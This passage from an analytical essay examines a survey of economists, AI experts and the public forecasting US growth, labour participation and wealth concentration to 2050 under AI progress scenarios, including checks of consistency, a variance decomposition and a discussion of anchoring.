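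| General public | 18% | 80% | 4.5% | 58% |

Respondents were very uncertain about outcomes in the rapid scenario. The typical economist gives an 80% chance that growth will be between 1% and 7%, and the same chance that participation will be between 45.5% and 61%. For the top tenth's share of wealth, the 80% range is 70% to 85% for economists and 70% to 90% for AI experts. That share is 71.2% today, so the typical economist sees more than a one in ten chance that wealth will become less concentrated even with rapid progress.

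### Richer households with a smaller share

In the rapid scenario, economists expect most people to become richer but fall further behind the richest tenth. The growth rates they forecast would make the economy about 2.3 times as large in 2050 as in 2025. If total wealth grew equally fast and the poorer 90% of households' share of it fell from 28.8% to 20%, those households would own 1.6 times as much as they do now (2.3 × 20/28.8), and the richest tenth would own 2.6 times as much.

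The forecasts for income are less optimistic. The median household's income would be only 24% higher in an economy 2.3 times as large. AI experts expect much faster economic growth in the rapid scenario than in the moderate one (5.3% a year against 4%), but almost the same median income ($95,000 against $94,500).

*Groupthink*, a critical blog post drafted with help from AI models, objects that the economists don't explain why median income would rise at all while labour's share falls. Growth could explain it. If the economy were 2.3 times as large and labour's share fell from 55.5% to 45%, total pay would still be about 1.9 times its current level. It is harder to explain why the median household would gain so much less, though population growth and wider gaps between high and low earners could account for some of the difference. The forecasts may also be inconsistent with each other, since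 the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people.

### Whether the scenarios add up to the overall forecast

We can check the economists' figures with the averaging formula, by weighting each scenario's forecast by its probability. For the top tenth's share of wealth in 2050, this gives

0.386 × 73.1% + 0.474 × 75% + 0.14 × 80% = 75.0%

which matches their overall forecast of 75%. The same calculation gives growth of 2.6%, against an overall forecast of 2.5%, and participation of 57.6%, against 58.3%. The AI experts' answers fit less well. Their scenarios imply growth of 3.7%, but their overall forecast is 3.0%.

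The close match for economists is partly due to Karger and colleagues asking people to reconsider forecasts that contradicted each other. The check is also approximate, because the formula is exact for one person's averages and these are medians across many people. A few very high answers can make the medians disagree even when each person's forecasts are consistent, and a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more in the rapid scenario.

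A median can also hide an unlikely extreme. Suppose an economist expects the top tenth to hold about 74% of wealth without rapid progress, give or take six points, and gives rapid progress a 14% chance. Her overall median will be about 75% whether she thinks rapid progress would raise the share to 90% or to 99%. Her average would be about 76% in the first case and 77.5% in the second. Readers can infer very little about her forecast for rapid progress from the overall median, so those worried about extreme concentration will learn more from the forecasts for rapid progress and their ranges.

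### What the forecasters disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance of the forecasts into four parts. To do this, they combined the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast.

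| Source of variance among economists | Growth, 2030 | Wealth share of the top 10%, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.0% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Their disagreement with one another is almost entirely about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, so most of it would remain even if they knew which scenario was coming. Irene and Hugh, the invented pair, likewise agreed on the chance of a break but not on its consequences.

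The Marginal Revolution blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* calls the survey "the best set of estimates we have" and quotes a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI's capabilities. The summary overstates the disagreement, because nearly all of that share is individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and disagreement between people accounts for only 0.3%.

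These percentages depend on how much the economists think AI matters. The part of the variance that comes from not knowing the scenario is roughly

chance of rapid × chance of not rapid × (difference in growth)²

Economists expect growth up to 2030 to be about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others, so this part is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12. The total variance is about 2.2, so the share is about 5%, as in the table. If economists had the same beliefs about AI progress but thought rapid progress would add five points instead of one, this part would be 3.0, or nearly 60% of the new total. The size of the effect also changes how much economists disagree about growth. If one gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance and another gives it 7%, their growth forecasts differ by 0.13 points if rapid progress adds one point, but by 0.65 if it adds five.

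Karger and colleagues' result holds for the economists in their sample but may not hold in the wider debate. Disagreement about AI progress barely changes the forecasts of people who expect that progress to have little effect on the economy. Cunningham could still be right about people who expect explosive growth from advanced AI. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may not include the most extreme views in the AI industry.

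Respondents may also have interpreted the same scenario differently, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may have been about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because the people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI every month, asked a shorter version of the same questions. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey (the 14% figure is the average). Yet the panel's economists did not expect rapid progress to change the economy much more. Their median forecasts for 2050 under that scenario were almost the same, with the top tenth again holding 80% of wealth, participation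 at 55% and growth slightly higher at 4%. Because the panel had different members, we can't tell whether opinion had shifted over the winter or the panel's economists had always expected faster progress.

### Caution or anchoring

In the rapid scenario, machines can do most human work by 2030, yet economists expect more than half of adults to be in the labour force in 2050. They put unemployment at 6%, below its level after the 2008 financial crisis. They may be sensibly accounting for how slowly economies change, or they may be anchoring, which means staying too close to a familiar number.

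The economists' written explanations support the more charitable interpretation. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity much. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and businesses need time to reorganise. Some economists pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration to hold growth back.

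*Groupthink* objects that the economists' reasoning mixes up things that offset the gains from AI, such as trade wars and an ageing population, with things that limit its use, such as a shortage of chips. A shortage of chips or a slow reorganisation of firms could explain why growth in the late 2040s would be only 1.5 percentage points higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. An ageing population can't explain this, because it slows growth in every scenario.

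Slow adoption explains the forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. If firms need twenty years to make use of AI, growth should be much faster in the late 2040s than in the late 2020s. The AI experts' forecasts follow that pattern, rising from 3.7% to 5.3%, but the economists' rise only from 3.3% to 3.5%. The economists may expect a boom in the 2030s that has faded by 2050, but the survey didn't cover the years in between.

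Karger and colleagues acknowledge that historical data may have anchored the forecasts, because the survey displayed it prominently while people were making them. They also list a precedent for each of the economists' figures in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper. American economic growth last averaged 3.5% over a decade in 1992–2001. Labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. The top tenth last held 80% of the wealth in 1939.

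These precedents come from different periods, so a forecaster can keep every number within its historical range and still describe an economy that has never existed. In the 1960s, a low participation rate didn't mean that machines had taken people's jobs, and the fast growth after the Second World War came when wealth was unusually equal.

The rapid scenario provides the strongest reason to suspect anchoring. The historical evidence that capital needs workers comes from machines that couldn't do most human tasks, but in this scenario they can. Under that assumption, some theoretical models predict an enormous acceleration in growth. Karger and colleagues cite work that discusses growth of around 30% a year, far above any group's median forecast. But those models usually assume that AI can do all tasks, while in the scenario it can do only most of them, and a few tasks that only people can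 do might be enough to hold growth back.

Some respondents assumed slower progress in robotics than the scenario described, which complicates both interpretations. They were forecasting an economy that still needs people for physical work, where modest effects are quite plausible. Their caution may be sound, but their forecasts don't apply to the scenario as written.

I find the cautious interpretation convincing for 2030 but much less so for 2050. Researchers could test it by repeating the survey with the historical charts hidden from a random half of respondents. If the two halves gave similar forecasts for the rapid scenario, the charts at least would not be the cause.

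A forecast of 80% is also less timid for wealth than it may seem, because wealth shares change slowly. The top tenth's share rose from 62.7% in 1985 to 71.2% in 2023, or about 0.22 points a year. Reaching 80% by 2050 would take about 0.33 points a year, which is about 50% faster. The overall forecast of 75% implies a rise of only 0.14 points a year, so economists expect wealth to concentrate more slowly than it has since 1985. However, the share in 1985 was the lowest in recent decades. It had reached 73.2% by 2013 and has fallen slightly since, so a forecaster who started from 2013 would see no upward trend.

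### Limits of the survey

All of these forecasts are about the United States, and therefore can't show whether poor countries would continue to catch up with rich ones.

The forecasts also stop at 2050, which may be too early to show whether the top tenth's share of wealth will keep rising or level off. For that share to rise from 71.2% to 80% by then, the top tenth's wealth has to grow about 1.8% a year faster than everyone else's. If that difference lasted another century, the top tenth would own 96% of the wealth in 2150. If it disappeared in 2050, the share would stay at 80%. An economist who expects runaway inequality could therefore give the same answer for 2050 as one who expects a modest, permanent increase.

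The wealth forecasts also include guesses about policy, since many economists mentioned taxes and redistribution when explaining their answers, so we can't tell from them what a particular tax would do. The survey asked about six policies, including a universal basic income and a tax on the electricity AI uses, but only about their effects on growth and participation. It didn't include a general tax on capital, the remedy that Piketty, Trammell and Patel favour. The groups also disagree far more about policy than about the economy. Only 14% of economists support a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

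The top tenth is also a broad group of about 13 million households, including many doctors and small-business owners. If it held 80% of American wealth, that wealth might be spread fairly evenly across the whole group, or a few hundred people might own most of it. The survey doesn't separate these cases, although they would differ greatly in who controls the country's factories and computers.

None of the survey's main outcomes measures political power. An economist who expects the top tenth to own 80% of the wealth may think that voters will still be able to tax that wealth in 2050, or that voters will have permanently lost the power to do so.
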